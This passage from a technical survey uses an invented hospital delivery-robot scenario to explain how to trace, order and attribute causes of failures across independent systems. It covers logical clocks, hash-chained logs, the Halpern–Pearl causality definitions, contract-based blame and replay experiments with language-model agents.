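A search for the delivery's identifier would find the assignment, the robot's request and the lift controller's receipt. It would miss the three events that delayed the robot (the corridor closure, the change to saving mode and the cleaning robot at the door) because none of them was part of the delivery.

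Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, describe two such cases in a factory. In the first, two copies of a control program share a database. One handles a request to start processing a batch, the other handles a request to stop, and each then announces what it did. The database put the requests in order, but the announcements don't include that order, so another computer can receive "stop" before "start". In the second, a furnace controller reports a fire, a monitor reports that the fire is out, and the controller reports a second fire. These events are connected through the fire and not through any message, so the monitor's report can arrive last, and the recipient then wrongly concludes that nothing is burning.

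Cheriton and Skeen recommend numbering the states of a shared object. If each status record for a batch has a version number, the recipient can put "start" and "stop" in the right order even if they arrive out of order. The lift controller could likewise number each change in lift 2's state and include the current number in its replies. A robot that stored the number would have a record of which state it acted on.

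The floor in front of the lift has no controller to do the numbering, so the useful extra field there is a position on a shared map, which Houzé's central reasoner would also need. An investigator can then search for everything that stood at the door of lift 2 between 10:00 and 10:29. Kopetz calls invisible channels a severe impediment to understanding and recommends sending messages in a way that lets an observer listen without disturbing the components. This works for hidden messages but not for a parked robot.

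### Traces of language-model agents

Language-model agents mostly affect one another through messages and tool calls, so an identifier passed along with these covers more of what happens between them, although agents can also share files and databases. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for common tracing formats. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which it publishes, defines names for the fields of an agent's trace. A span is the record of one operation, such as calling an agent or running a tool. The fields include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and settings such as the random seed. Separate fields record the model the program requested and the model that answered, which can differ.

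The conventions make recording content optional, and by default a trace leaves out the model's input and output messages, the agent's instructions and the list of tools it could use. This default is reasonable, since messages often contain personal data and tool lists can be long. But the resulting trace shows which agent called which and how long it took, without showing what either agent wrote. The tool list is also the closest thing to a record of rejected alternatives. Without it, nobody can tell whether an agent decided against a tool or never had it.

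OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions, and one renamed the field for the model's provider. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older tracing software to keep the old names as the default. Two agents can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names for the same thing, so it helps to record which version each one follows.

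Agents often call tools that run outside their own program. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting language models to tools, fixed the names under which W3C's identifiers are sent with these calls. This lets a trace that starts in the user's application continue through the tool's server to whatever that server calls. According to the project's proposal, a product that added its own prefix to `traceparent` would break the trace. A proposal for Agent Client Protocol, which connects applications to agents, would adopt the same names to avoid this problem.

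Standardising the identifiers' names is not enough to produce a trace. According to *Server Context*, the documentation for one of the Model Context Protocol's software kits, the kit is guaranteed to pass the identifiers through unchanged, but developers have to connect them to a tracing tool themselves.

The 2026 version of the standard also removed the session identifier that linked a client's calls. A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model a label, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The label could help investigators because it appears in the calls themselves, but only if the trace includes the arguments.

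### Which event came first

Joined logs still need an order. Suppose an investigator merges the hospital's logs by timestamp, and every clock except the lift controller's is correct:

| Stamped time | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | Delivery robot | Requests lift 2 |
| 10:04:30 | Lift controller | Puts lift 2 in saving mode |
| 10:05:00 | Scheduler | Finds "waiting" |
| 10:05:31 | Lift controller | Receives the request |

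Lift 2 had been in saving mode for a minute when the robot sent its request, which took one second to arrive. In the logs, however, the lift appears to have been running when the request was sent, and the request appears to have taken 91 seconds, so an investigator could easily blame the network.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that does not depend on clocks. An event a happened before an event b, written a → b, in these cases only:

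1. a and b are events in the same component, and a comes first.
2. a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
3. There is an event c such that a → c and c → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, a and b are concurrent, which means the relation does not determine their order. They need not have happened at the same moment.

The lift controller gave saving mode the sequence number 811 and the receipt of the request a higher one, so saving mode → receipt. Lift 2 was therefore already in saving mode when the request arrived, however wrong the clock was. The second rule gives sending → receipt. But no chain of events connects saving mode with the sending of the request, so these two are concurrent. We cannot tell from the messages alone whether lift 2 was still running when the robot sent the request or had already stopped serving.

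Lamport also showed how to number events consistently with this order, using logical clocks. Each component keeps a counter and increases it between events. Every message includes the sender's count, and the recipient moves its own counter past that number if necessary. If a → b, then a has the lower number.

A lower number does not, however, show that one event happened before another. Suppose the lift controller's counter stands at 3 when saving mode starts, and the robot's stands at 7 when it sends the request. The lift controller then numbers the receipt 8. On a morning when the lift was busier, the same events could have been numbered 20, 7 and 21. Saving mode has a lower number than the sending in the first case and a higher one in the second, although their order has not changed. Vector clocks, a later extension, avoid this by keeping a separate count for every component. They can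 show that two events are concurrent, but they cannot put those events in order.

Ordering events by timestamp requires physical clocks that disagree by less than the time between the events. The switch to saving mode and the request were 60 seconds apart, but the lift controller's clock was 90 seconds off, so the timestamps put them in the wrong order. Lamport says that typical crystal clocks have a rate error of at most one part in a million. At that rate, a clock would need almost three years to gain 90 seconds, so somebody probably set this one wrong.

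Messages can keep clocks together. In Lamport's method, each message carries the sender's clock time, and the recipient moves its clock forward if it is behind that time plus the shortest possible delay. Under this method, two clocks differ by at most about

ε = d(2κτ + ξ)

Here d is the largest number of steps a message needs between any two components, κ is the rate error, τ is the longest interval between messages on a link and ξ is the unpredictable part of the delay. With two steps, a message every minute and up to 0.1 seconds of unpredictable delay, ε is about 0.2 seconds, nearly all of it from the unpredictable delay. Because the clocks are never set back, they all keep up with the fastest one, and every clock in the hospital could end up 90 seconds fast. The logs would still join correctly, because joining only requires the clocks to agree with one another. Kopetz recommends a common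 time base for all parts of a system of systems, and a shared time server is usually the simplest way to get one.

If nobody synchronised the clocks beforehand, an investigator may be able to estimate the error from the messages. Let θ be how far the lift controller's clock is ahead of the robot's. The request left at 10:04:00 by the robot's clock and arrived at 10:05:31 by the lift controller's, so θ plus the travel time is 91 seconds, and θ is at most 91 seconds. This message alone fits a correct clock and a very slow network equally well. Suppose the lift controller had also acknowledged the request at once, and the robot had received the reply at 10:04:02 by its own clock. Then θ minus the reply's travel time would be 89 seconds, so θ would be at least 89 seconds. Provided that neither clock jumped in the meantime, this would place saving mode between 10:02:59 and 10:03:01 on the robot's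 clock, about a minute before the request.

A tool that merges logs should first order events by sequence numbers and message links. It should use timestamps only for pairs of events that these leave unordered, and mark any pair whose order clock error could reverse.

Even a correct ordering of events can leave out a connection between them. In an example of Lamport's, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The friend's request can get the lower number because the system has no record of the call. Similarly, without a message between the two robots, the cleaning robot's stop at 10:03:30 is concurrent with everything the delivery robot did, even though the stop blocked the door the delivery robot needed.

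The opposite mistake is to treat every earlier event as a cause. Cheriton and Skeen point out that happened-before indicates only potential causality, since a component may send a message just after receiving another for an unrelated reason, such as a timer. Saving mode came before the receipt of the request, so it is a candidate cause. But the medicine would not have arrived sooner without saving mode, because the cleaning robot would still have been at the door.

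### How much history to keep

Event records take much less space than raw inputs. If each of the five components wrote ten 1,000-byte records a second, the total would be about 4.3 gigabytes a day, and an ordinary disk could hold months of records. A single camera stream at one megabyte a second adds 86 gigabytes a day.

*Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Parra Ullauri, 2022) combines two ways of handling this for systems that change their own behaviour while running. One is to keep the full history in a temporal graph database, which stores things, the links between them and how both changed over time. With such a database, an investigator could look up the mode of lift 2 at 10:04:00 and follow a link to the forecast it was based on. People can use the history while the system is running or for forensic analysis afterwards.

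Where storage or response time is limited, Parra Ullauri adds complex event processing, which checks a stream of events against patterns and keeps only the matches. In one case study, airborne base stations learn by trial and error, and the technique filters their history for moments of exploration, when the learner tries something other than its best known option.

A filter for the hospital could look for robots that wait 60 seconds for a lift. It would find a match at 10:05:00, two minutes after saving mode began and four minutes after the corridor closed. If the filter stored only the match, it would lose the events that led to the wait. To keep them, it would need to buffer roughly the last ten minutes of events and save them with the match.

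A buffer does not help with failures that nobody wrote a pattern for, and in a system of systems those failures are often the ones that need explaining. The hospital would do better to keep all the small event records for as long as disk space allows, and to use patterns only for bulky inputs such as video.

### Recorders and tamper evidence

On a robot, a "black box" like the one Winikoff proposes is useful only if it survives the failure. Like a flight recorder, it should have its own storage and power supply, and the robot's software should be able to add records but not change them. The recorder can overwrite its oldest records until a trigger, such as a collision or a missed deadline, locks the relevant ones. It should keep recording for a while after the trigger, because what the robot did next may matter. It makes sense to separate a software agent from its log in the same way, because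 a language-model agent that can edit files on its own machine could delete the log, even if only during routine file cleanup.

None of this prevents a company from tampering with its own records. If the lift company holds the only copy of a log that might show it at fault, the other four companies have reason to doubt that log. A tamper-evident log makes changes to its records detectable, though it cannot prevent them.

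The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short code, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same code. The code for each record covers both the record and the code before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is record number n, hₙ is its code and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 811, its code and all later codes change.

The lift company could still change the record and recalculate the rest of the chain. To rule this out, it would send the hospital its latest code every minute. The code sent at 10:04 would cover the change to saving mode at 10:03, so if the company later altered that record, the recalculated chain would no longer match the code the hospital held. The hospital would not need to see the records, so the arrangement suits companies that keep their logs private until a contract or a law requires them to hand the logs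 over.

A hash chain cannot show that a record was correct when it was written, so the stamp of 10:04:30 would pass every check. It also cannot reveal an event that the component never recorded. The other companies' logs can help with this, because each message should appear in both the sender's log and the receiver's. If the robot's log contains a request and the lift controller's log has no receipt with the same identifier, either the message got lost or a record is missing. No other log records the cleaning robot's position, so checking it would require, for example, a sensor at the lift door.

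## Working out which events caused the outcome

The five logs, once joined and put in order, record many events before the late delivery, most of which made no difference to it. An actual cause is an event that did make a difference to this particular outcome. A general tendency, such as parked robots delaying deliveries, can hold even if the robot parked at lift 2 that morning delayed nothing.

Three events in the hospital are obvious candidates: the corridor closure (C), saving mode (E) and the parked cleaning robot (P). One formula gives the outcome for every combination of them:

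L = C ∧ (E ∨ P)

In words, the medicine is late (L) if the corridor is closed and lift 2 has at least one of its two problems.

### The but-for test

The simplest way to check a candidate cause is the but-for test, which courts use. A caused B if, but for A, B would not have happened. With the corridor open, the medicine would have arrived at 10:08, so C passes. Without saving mode, the medicine would still have arrived at 10:29, because the cleaning robot was at the door, so E fails. P fails too, because without the cleaning robot, lift 2 would still have been in saving mode.

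An investigator who stopped there would report the corridor closure as the only cause. The lift company and the cleaning contractor could each truthfully say that the medicine would still have been late without their product's part in the delay. But if neither lift problem had occurred, the medicine would have arrived at 10:11, so together they clearly mattered.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the same pattern in a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so neither passes the but-for test. Although the test can miss causes in this way, Halpern proves that any single event that passes it is a cause under every version of the definition he developed with Pearl for such cases. It therefore makes sense to run the but-for test first.

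### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl, two computer scientists, describe a situation with variables and equations, such as the formula for L. The notation [X ← x′]φ means that φ would hold if someone set X to x′ and left all the other equations alone. An event X = x, which may combine several single events, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
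2. φ depends on X in some permitted set of circumstances.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ only in the circumstances they permit. In the updated version, from 2005, an investigator may also imagine changes to other events. The investigator divides the variables into two groups, W and Z, with X in Z, and looks for values x′ and w such that

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

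and, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z,

[X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ

Here z stands for the actual values of the variables in Z. The first line is the but-for test in the imagined circumstances. The second line requires that the outcome still occur when X = x, even if the investigator makes only some of the imagined changes or resets other variables to their actual values.

To test saving mode (E), we suppose that the cleaning robot was not there (W contains P, and w is 0). The medicine is then on time without saving mode and late with it, and it stays late if the cleaning robot returns to the door. So E is a cause by itself, and by the same argument so is each of P and C.

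In the modified version, from 2015, the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not imagine new values for them. With w* for the actual values, the second condition shrinks to one line:

[X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

Saving mode now fails the test for being a cause, because the cleaning robot has to stay where it was. "E and P" passes as a joint cause, since the medicine arrives on time if both are removed but not if only one is. The modified version therefore gives two causes, C and "E and P", and E is only part of the second.

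Halpern supports the stricter rule with a story about an assassin who decides not to poison someone's coffee and a bodyguard who adds an antidote anyway. Under the updated version, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison, but most people would disagree. Under the modified version, it is only part of a joint cause, together with the assassin's decision. However, most people would call the lightning a cause of the forest fire rather than part of a cause, and Halpern concedes that this arguably favours the older versions.

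The choice depends on who is asking. The updated version directly answers whether a company's product contributed to the delay. The joint cause "E and P" is more useful to a maintainer because it shows that fixing only one of the two lift problems would not have prevented the delay.

Delays often add up, and whether one counts as a cause then depends on the threshold for the outcome. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies pass the but-for test. If it takes 50, neither passes, and under the modified version they are a joint cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified version. Under the older versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. Similarly,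 if a robot with a delivery deadline loses two minutes at a door and five at a lift, whether the door counts as a cause depends on how much time the robot had to spare.

### Scores, shares and repair sets

A list of causes does not show how much each one mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the hospital example, the outcome already depends on C, so C's responsibility is 1. The outcome depends on E only after one other change, removing the cleaning robot, so E's responsibility is 1/2.

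The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a cost fairly among those who jointly produced it. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys its use for measuring how much each event influenced an outcome. In the hospital example, the calculation starts with none of the three events and adds them one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. In each order, the event whose addition makes the medicine late gets the credit. That event is E in the order C, E, P, P in the order C, P, E, and C in the other four. C's share is therefore 4/6, and E and P have 1/6 each.

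A minimal repair set is a set of events whose correction would have prevented the failure, while correcting only some of them would not. The hospital failure has two minimal repair sets, {C} and {E, P}. In this simple model, these are the same as the causes under the modified definition.

| Event | Passes the but-for test | Responsibility | Shapley share | Minimal repair set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
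| Corridor closure (C) | Yes | 1 | 2/3 | {C} |
| Saving mode (E) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | {E, P} |
| Parked robot (P) | No | 1/2 | 1/6 | {E, P} |

Responsibility does not show which events would have to be fixed together to prevent the outcome. If a spill had also made the corridor impassable, all four events would have a responsibility of 1/2. Cleaning up the spill and keeping lift 2 in service would still have left the medicine late, but a manager might reasonably conclude from the equal values that fixing any two events would have been enough.

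Shapley shares add up to 1, which makes them convenient for splitting a bill, but they may not show whether a repair would work. In another hypothetical hospital, a delivery is late if the corridor is closed or if both lift problems occur, so L = C ∨ (E ∧ P). The shares are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but opening the corridor would not have been enough to prevent the delay, and someone would also have had to fix one of the lift problems.

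Repair sets avoid both problems, but they do not show which repair is sensible. The set {C} looks like the simplest repair, but the door controller may have closed the corridor to contain an infection. Repair sets also do not rank events, and a long trace may have a great many repair sets.

None of the three is a measure of fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and available alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement. They separately define an agent's degree of blame as the responsibility it should have expected given what it knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which one. That marksman's responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

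The distinction between responsibility and blame matters for the scheduler, which sent no porter. Suppose one in fifty deliveries showing "waiting" at that stage arrives late, and a porter would have prevented each of those delays. The scheduler's responsibility for this late delivery is then 1, since a porter would have arrived at 10:13, but its degree of blame is 1/50. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know, and the hospital could argue that its scheduler should have known which mode the lift was in.

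### How the answer depends on the model

The scheduler was not among the three candidates. Let N stand for its failure to send a porter. The formula becomes

L = C ∧ (E ∨ P) ∧ N

N passes the but-for test, has a responsibility of 1 and forms a new repair set, {N}. The other three events keep the same responsibility and repair sets, but their Shapley shares fall, C's from 2/3 to 5/12 and E's and P's from 1/6 to 1/12 each. N's share is 5/12. If the companies had agreed to split the hospital's costs by Shapley share, the lift company could halve its bill by getting the scheduler added to the list.

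It is hard to know where a list of omissions should end, because a nurse or anyone else in the building could also have fetched the medicine. But leaving out all omissions would overlook the failure of a scheduler that was meant to detect late deliveries, so the investigator needs some standard for what each component was supposed to do.

Adding detail about how the delay came about can also change which events count as causes. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. A model that contains only the two throws cannot distinguish Suzy's from Billy's. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

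The cleaning contractor could use the same argument. Because of saving mode, lift 2 never came to the robot's floor, so the blocked door never stopped the delivery robot from boarding. The contractor could add a variable for "the blocked door stops the robot" and hold it at its actual value, "no". The medicine would then have been on time without saving mode, so E becomes a cause by itself and P is no longer even part of a cause.

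The lift company can reply that, in the imagined run, the lift comes and the delivery robot boards it even though the cleaning robot is standing at the door. Chockler and Halpern discuss a refinement that excludes such unreasonable circumstances. With that run excluded, "E and P" is a joint cause again.

In the contractor's more detailed model, the medicine is late in exactly the same cases as in the simple formula, but the causes differ. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, regard this as one of the most serious flaws of the approach. They argue that logically equivalent models should give the same causes, because the result should not depend on how someone tells the story. They also object to the field's practice of testing definitions against intuitions about a few textbook examples, and would begin by stating what a definition has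 to achieve.

Halpern sees the dependence on models as an advantage. If people care about the mechanism, the model should include a variable for it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) adds that there is not necessarily a right model, and that the definition rightly shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation.

That may be reasonable for a philosophical discussion, but in the hospital each company would propose the model that suits it. Repair sets are safer in such a dispute because they depend on the list of candidates and on what would have happened without them, and the contractor's extra variable changes neither. Whatever measure investigators use, they should publish the model with the result.

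Anyone doing this analysis also needs to show that the model is right. According to Gössler and colleagues, the logs must contain the observations needed to determine the causes, and the model must match the system that produced the logs. The formula for L is correct because we invented the hospital and its rules. In a real hospital, someone would have to establish from documents, tests or replays that the delivery robot needed both a clear door and a lift in service.

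### Blame by contract

Contracts, meaning precise specifications of what each component may do, can supply the missing standard. Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet (2010), in *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation*, proposed a formal way to decide which breaches of contract caused a failure. Gössler and Le Métayer (2015), in *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems*, ask what would have happened if a given component had behaved correctly. Only components that broke their contracts are candidate causes, which keeps the list short.

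*Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) illustrates the difficulty of identifying causes with an example in which three processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. The second and third processes both start too early. The second overlaps with the first and breaks the rule, but the resource is free by the time the third starts, so its early start does no harm.

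To check the second process, an investigator might simply replace its record with a correct one. But the resource keeps its own record, which still shows the early access, so the two records now contradict each other and describe a run that could never have happened. Gössler and Aştefănoaei avoid this in four steps:

1. Cut the suspected component's record at the point where it broke its contract.
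2. Cut every other record at the point where it no longer fits a run in which the suspect behaved correctly. They call the remaining parts "unaffected prefixes".
3. Continue the run in every way the contracts allow. If a component that is not under suspicion broke its contract in the part that remains, keep that part as recorded.
4. Blame the suspect if the failure occurs in none of these runs.

Suppose the cleaning contractor had promised that its robots never stop at lift doors, and the lift company had promised to keep lifts in service during timed deliveries. Correcting only the cleaning robot leaves lift 2 in saving mode, and the medicine is still late. Correcting only the lift leaves the door blocked. Under this method, then, neither company alone is to blame. But an investigator can also suspect several components together, and correcting both gives an arrival at 10:11, so the two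 companies are jointly to blame.

*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems* (Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2019) distinguishes two questions that the companies would otherwise confuse in their dispute. The first is whether correct behaviour by a group of components would have prevented the failure despite everyone else's faults. The second is whether the group's faults would have been enough to cause the failure if everyone else had behaved correctly. For the lift company alone, the answer to the first question is no, and the answer to the second is yes, given the closed corridor and the missing porter. The answers are the same for the contractor.

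### A counterexample and the replies to it

The hard part of the method is working out how correcting one component would have changed the others. *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) reports a counterexample from Wang's group in which an early version of the contract method missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behaviour affected another's.

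This kind of mistake can arise in a simplified version of the hospital example, with no cleaning robot and saving mode as the only lift problem. An investigator corrects the lift but keeps the delivery robot's recorded decision to give up at 10:09. The delivery is still late in the corrected run, so the investigator concludes that the lift was not to blame, although the robot gave up only because the lift did not come.

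A later version of the framework used Lamport's happened-before relation to identify everything a fault could have influenced, and replaced it. Gössler and Aştefănoaei point out that in real-time systems, if the passage of time counts as an action all components take together, one fault appears to influence nearly everything after it. The method then discards too much of the record and identifies components as causes even though their faults did no harm.

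*A Causality Analysis Framework for Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for components that an investigator can observe only from outside. Gössler and Aştefănoaei criticise it for the opposite error, underestimating the spread of faults. Its corrected records can contradict one another, leaving no possible run. The claim that the failure occurs in none of the corrected runs is then true only because there are no such runs, and the suspect is blamed without good reason. Gössler and Aştefănoaei use unaffected prefixes to address both problems.

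Another difficulty is that components not under suspicion may also be faulty. Wang, Geoffroy, Gössler and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* with a pump that gives a patient pain relief. The patient's blood oxygen is at 71%, but the sensor reports 75%. The controller is also faulty and allows three units of infusion time instead of one. The patient's oxygen then drops to 69%, below the safe limit of 70%.

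To find out whether the sensor's fault caused this, the investigator corrects the reading to 71%, but nobody knows what a faulty controller would have done with that input. The contract can't be used to work it out, because the controller was not following it. The group's earlier work assumed that the controller's output would have stayed the same, which Wang and colleagues now admit can make the analysis imprecise. Where possible, they run the actual controller separately on the corrected input. In the hospital, this is feasible only if a company is willing to provide its component for a test, and the result depends on how accurate the re-run is.

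Wang and colleagues also check whether one component's fault caused another's. If bad data from the sensor had led the controller to break its contract, the controller would not be to blame.

According to Baier and colleagues, later work by Gössler and Stefani makes the rule for choosing alternative runs an explicit part of the analysis. Investigators can then at least see when they disagree because they compared the accident with different alternatives.

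Correcting a component can also mean changing its rule instead of one thing it did. In *Causality and Decision-making*, Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025) define an intervention as replacing the rule by which a component reacts to others. For the lift controller, the new rule could keep lifts in service whenever a robot with a timed delivery is on the way. This suits developers, who can change a program but not a past event. The new rule also affects every later decision in the run, so an investigator has to work out its effects beyond the switch at 10:03:00.

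### When nobody broke a contract

All these contract methods assume that the contracts, taken together, rule out the failure. Gössler and Aştefănoaei, Wang and colleagues, and Dimitrova and colleagues each build this assumption into their definition of a system, so if the system fails, at least one component must have broken its contract.

A system of systems often has no such guarantee. The cleaning contractor may have promised nothing about lifts, the lift company may have reserved the right to save energy, and the scheduler did perform its check. In that case the list of suspects is empty and the method has nothing to analyse. The late delivery still had a cause, but the contracts allowed it. This can easily happen when, in Rushby's terms, nobody thought of a requirement for the whole.

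The hospital can then use the minimal repair sets to look for the missing promise. It could require the door controller to keep a route open for timed deliveries, or require the scheduler to send a porter when a lift is unavailable. Alternatively, it could obtain promises from both the lift company and the cleaning contractor, since a promise from only one of them would not have helped that morning. The new promises would apply only to future deliveries and would not show that anyone was at fault for this one.

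*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes causing a failure from breaking a rule. Its example is the film *Flight*, in which a pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had not replaced a part. The method looks for causes among the steps that programs executed, whether or not a step broke a rule. It first finds a minimal beginning of the log that is enough to reproduce the failure, then removes steps that only allowed other programs to continue and whose content made no difference.

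In the paper's main example, a user checks a server's encryption key with three notaries and accepts the majority's answer. All three falsely confirm an attacker's key, and the attacker gets into the user's account. Two false answers would have been enough. The user's program needed a reply from the third notary before it could continue, but the content of that reply did not matter. Any of the three notaries could be the one whose answer did not matter, so there are three independent causes, each with a different pair of lying notaries. The user is also part of each cause, despite having followed the rules throughout.

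This approach identifies what was enough to produce the failure, whereas repair sets show what would have prevented it. In the hospital example with the scheduler included, the two minimal combinations of events that were enough for a late delivery were {C, E, N} and {C, P, N}. Each minimal repair set contains at least one event from each combination, which is why the repair set {E, P} needs both lift problems.

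Datta and colleagues' approach requires the programs and a log of their interactions, but not complete contracts. In their model, programs affect one another only by sending and receiving messages. If a cleaning robot blocked a door without sending a message, the blockage would not appear in the model unless someone had added the door as a participant.

### Searching for minimal repair sets

With four candidate events, people can check every combination by hand. A team of language-model agents may exchange hundreds of messages, and testing all single messages and pairs quickly becomes expensive. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, reduce the number of tests by using the connections between events:

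1. They draw a graph of the failed run, with messages and actions as points and dependencies as arrows, and drop every event from which no path leads to the failure.
2. They keep each remaining event as a candidate repair. They keep a pair only if its events come from different agents, neither event leads to the other, and their effects meet at a later point.
3. They replace each single candidate with a correct version and replay the rest of the run. If this prevents the failure, the event is a repair set, and they skip all pairs that contain it. Then they test the remaining pairs.

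With n candidates, testing every single event and every pair takes

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

replays, including one to confirm that the unchanged run still fails. For the four hospital events, that is 11. The method needs only 6: the unchanged run, the four single events and the pair {E, P}. It skips the other five pairs because each contains C or N, which are repair sets by themselves.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 120 artificial runs, in which four simulated agents performed operations on whole numbers. Each run had between 6 and 14 candidate events. In 90 of the runs, the failure had a single repair, two alternative repairs, or a pair of events that both needed correcting, like the two lift problems. The method found every minimal repair set in all 90, using 25.3 replays on average, compared with 56.3 for an exhaustive search.

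Replaying with one correction at a time missed every case in which both events needed correcting. Choosing the two events with the highest Shapley values found all of those cases, but it also returned a pair when one event would have been enough. It recovered the right set of events in only a third of all cases and took 3,285 replays on average.

The remaining 30 runs each had two faults, one of which led to the other. The method does not consider such pairs and returned no answer for these runs. It also cannot find repairs that need three or more corrections, so it would have missed the lift repair if lift 2 had had a third independent problem.

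The results also depend on a complete graph. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the arrows at random, the method recovered the exact collection in 55.2% of cases, down from 100%. In a system of systems, the missing arrows are unlikely to be random, because influences through physical surroundings leave no message. If the graph of the hospital run has no arrow from the cleaning robot to the delivery robot, the method drops P at the first step. It then finds {C} and {N} but misses {E, P}, and the result gives no sign that a repair is missing. Before relying on such a search, the hospital should add arrows for shared space, for example between any two robots whose recorded positions came close.

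Li and colleagues also ran 24 cases with real language-model agents. A planner divided an arithmetic problem between two solvers, and a fourth agent combined their answers. All four used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a calculator supplied the solvers with correct results. The researchers then changed the number that one or both solvers sent. The method found the right repair sets in all 24 cases and needed 10 calls to the model on average, compared with 21 for an exhaustive search. A language model that only read the log found a third of the repair sets, and none of those that required two corrections.

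Each case in these tests had only three candidate events, one of them irrelevant, and the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they had a correct version of every message to substitute. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not generate these corrections, so someone has to write them after a real failure. This is easy for a wrong number, but harder for a vague plan that three other agents then interpreted, where different corrections could lead to different repair sets. In the hospital, "lift 2 stays in service" is an obvious correction for saving mode, but for the cleaning robot, the investigator would have to decide where else it should have been at 10:03:30.

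## Testing a suspected cause by running the system again

Li and colleagues could confirm a repair because they were able to replay the failed run with the repair in place. Replay means running the system again from a recorded point, with or without a change. An investigator who wants to test a suspected cause this way takes four steps:

1. Restore the state the system was in just before the suspected event.
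2. Change that event and nothing else.
3. Let the system continue on its own until it reaches an outcome.
4. Restore the same state again, leave the event as it was, and let the system continue from there too.

The fourth step is needed because a re-run can differ from the original run for reasons unrelated to the change, such as a website responding differently the second time. The unchanged re-runs show how much the results vary without the change, which can't be learned by comparing the changed run only with the original.

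Suppose the hospital uses a simulation to test a new scheduler made up of two language-model agents. The first reads the robots' status messages and reports to the second, which decides whether to send a porter. In one simulated delivery, the first agent reports "waiting", the second sends nobody, and the medicine is late. The hospital suspects that the report's wording caused the delay. It restores the state just before the report, changes the report to "waiting, lift 2 unavailable", and runs the simulation from there. The medicine now arrives on time.

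### How many runs it takes

One changed run proves little here, because language models choose their words partly at random. The second agent might have sent a porter anyway. So the hospital runs the simulation 20 times with the original report and 20 times with the new one. The medicine is late in 16 of the unchanged runs and in 4 of the changed ones, a difference of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The standard error of that difference is

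√(0.8 × 0.2/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) ≈ 0.126

and 1.96 standard errors either side give a rough 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.85. The wording almost certainly matters, but how much it matters is still quite uncertain. With five runs in each group and the same proportions, the interval would start at about 0.1, so the hospital could barely rule out that the wording made no difference.

Four of the 20 unchanged runs ended on time, so a useless change would have looked like a success about one time in five if the hospital had tried it only once.

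The experiment shows that the vague report raises the chance of a late delivery from this point on, but the hospital wanted to know whether the report was an actual cause of the original delay, which means it must have made the difference in that particular run. If the clearer report never delays a medicine that would otherwise have been on time, the vague report made the difference in 0.6/0.8, or three quarters, of the late runs. The hospital can't tell whether the original run was one of them unless it can repeat that run with exactly the same random choices.

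### Why reading the transcript is not enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a person or a language model who only reads the finished transcript and names the mistake cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. Reading the transcript would, however, take much less work than running the system again.

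Mistakes are common even in successful runs. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, had a language model search 1,828 transcripts of agent teams for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. It found at least one in 75.2% of the failed runs and in 54.3% of the successful ones. A reader who knows that a run failed and finds an error in it can easily conclude, without good reason, that the error caused the failure.

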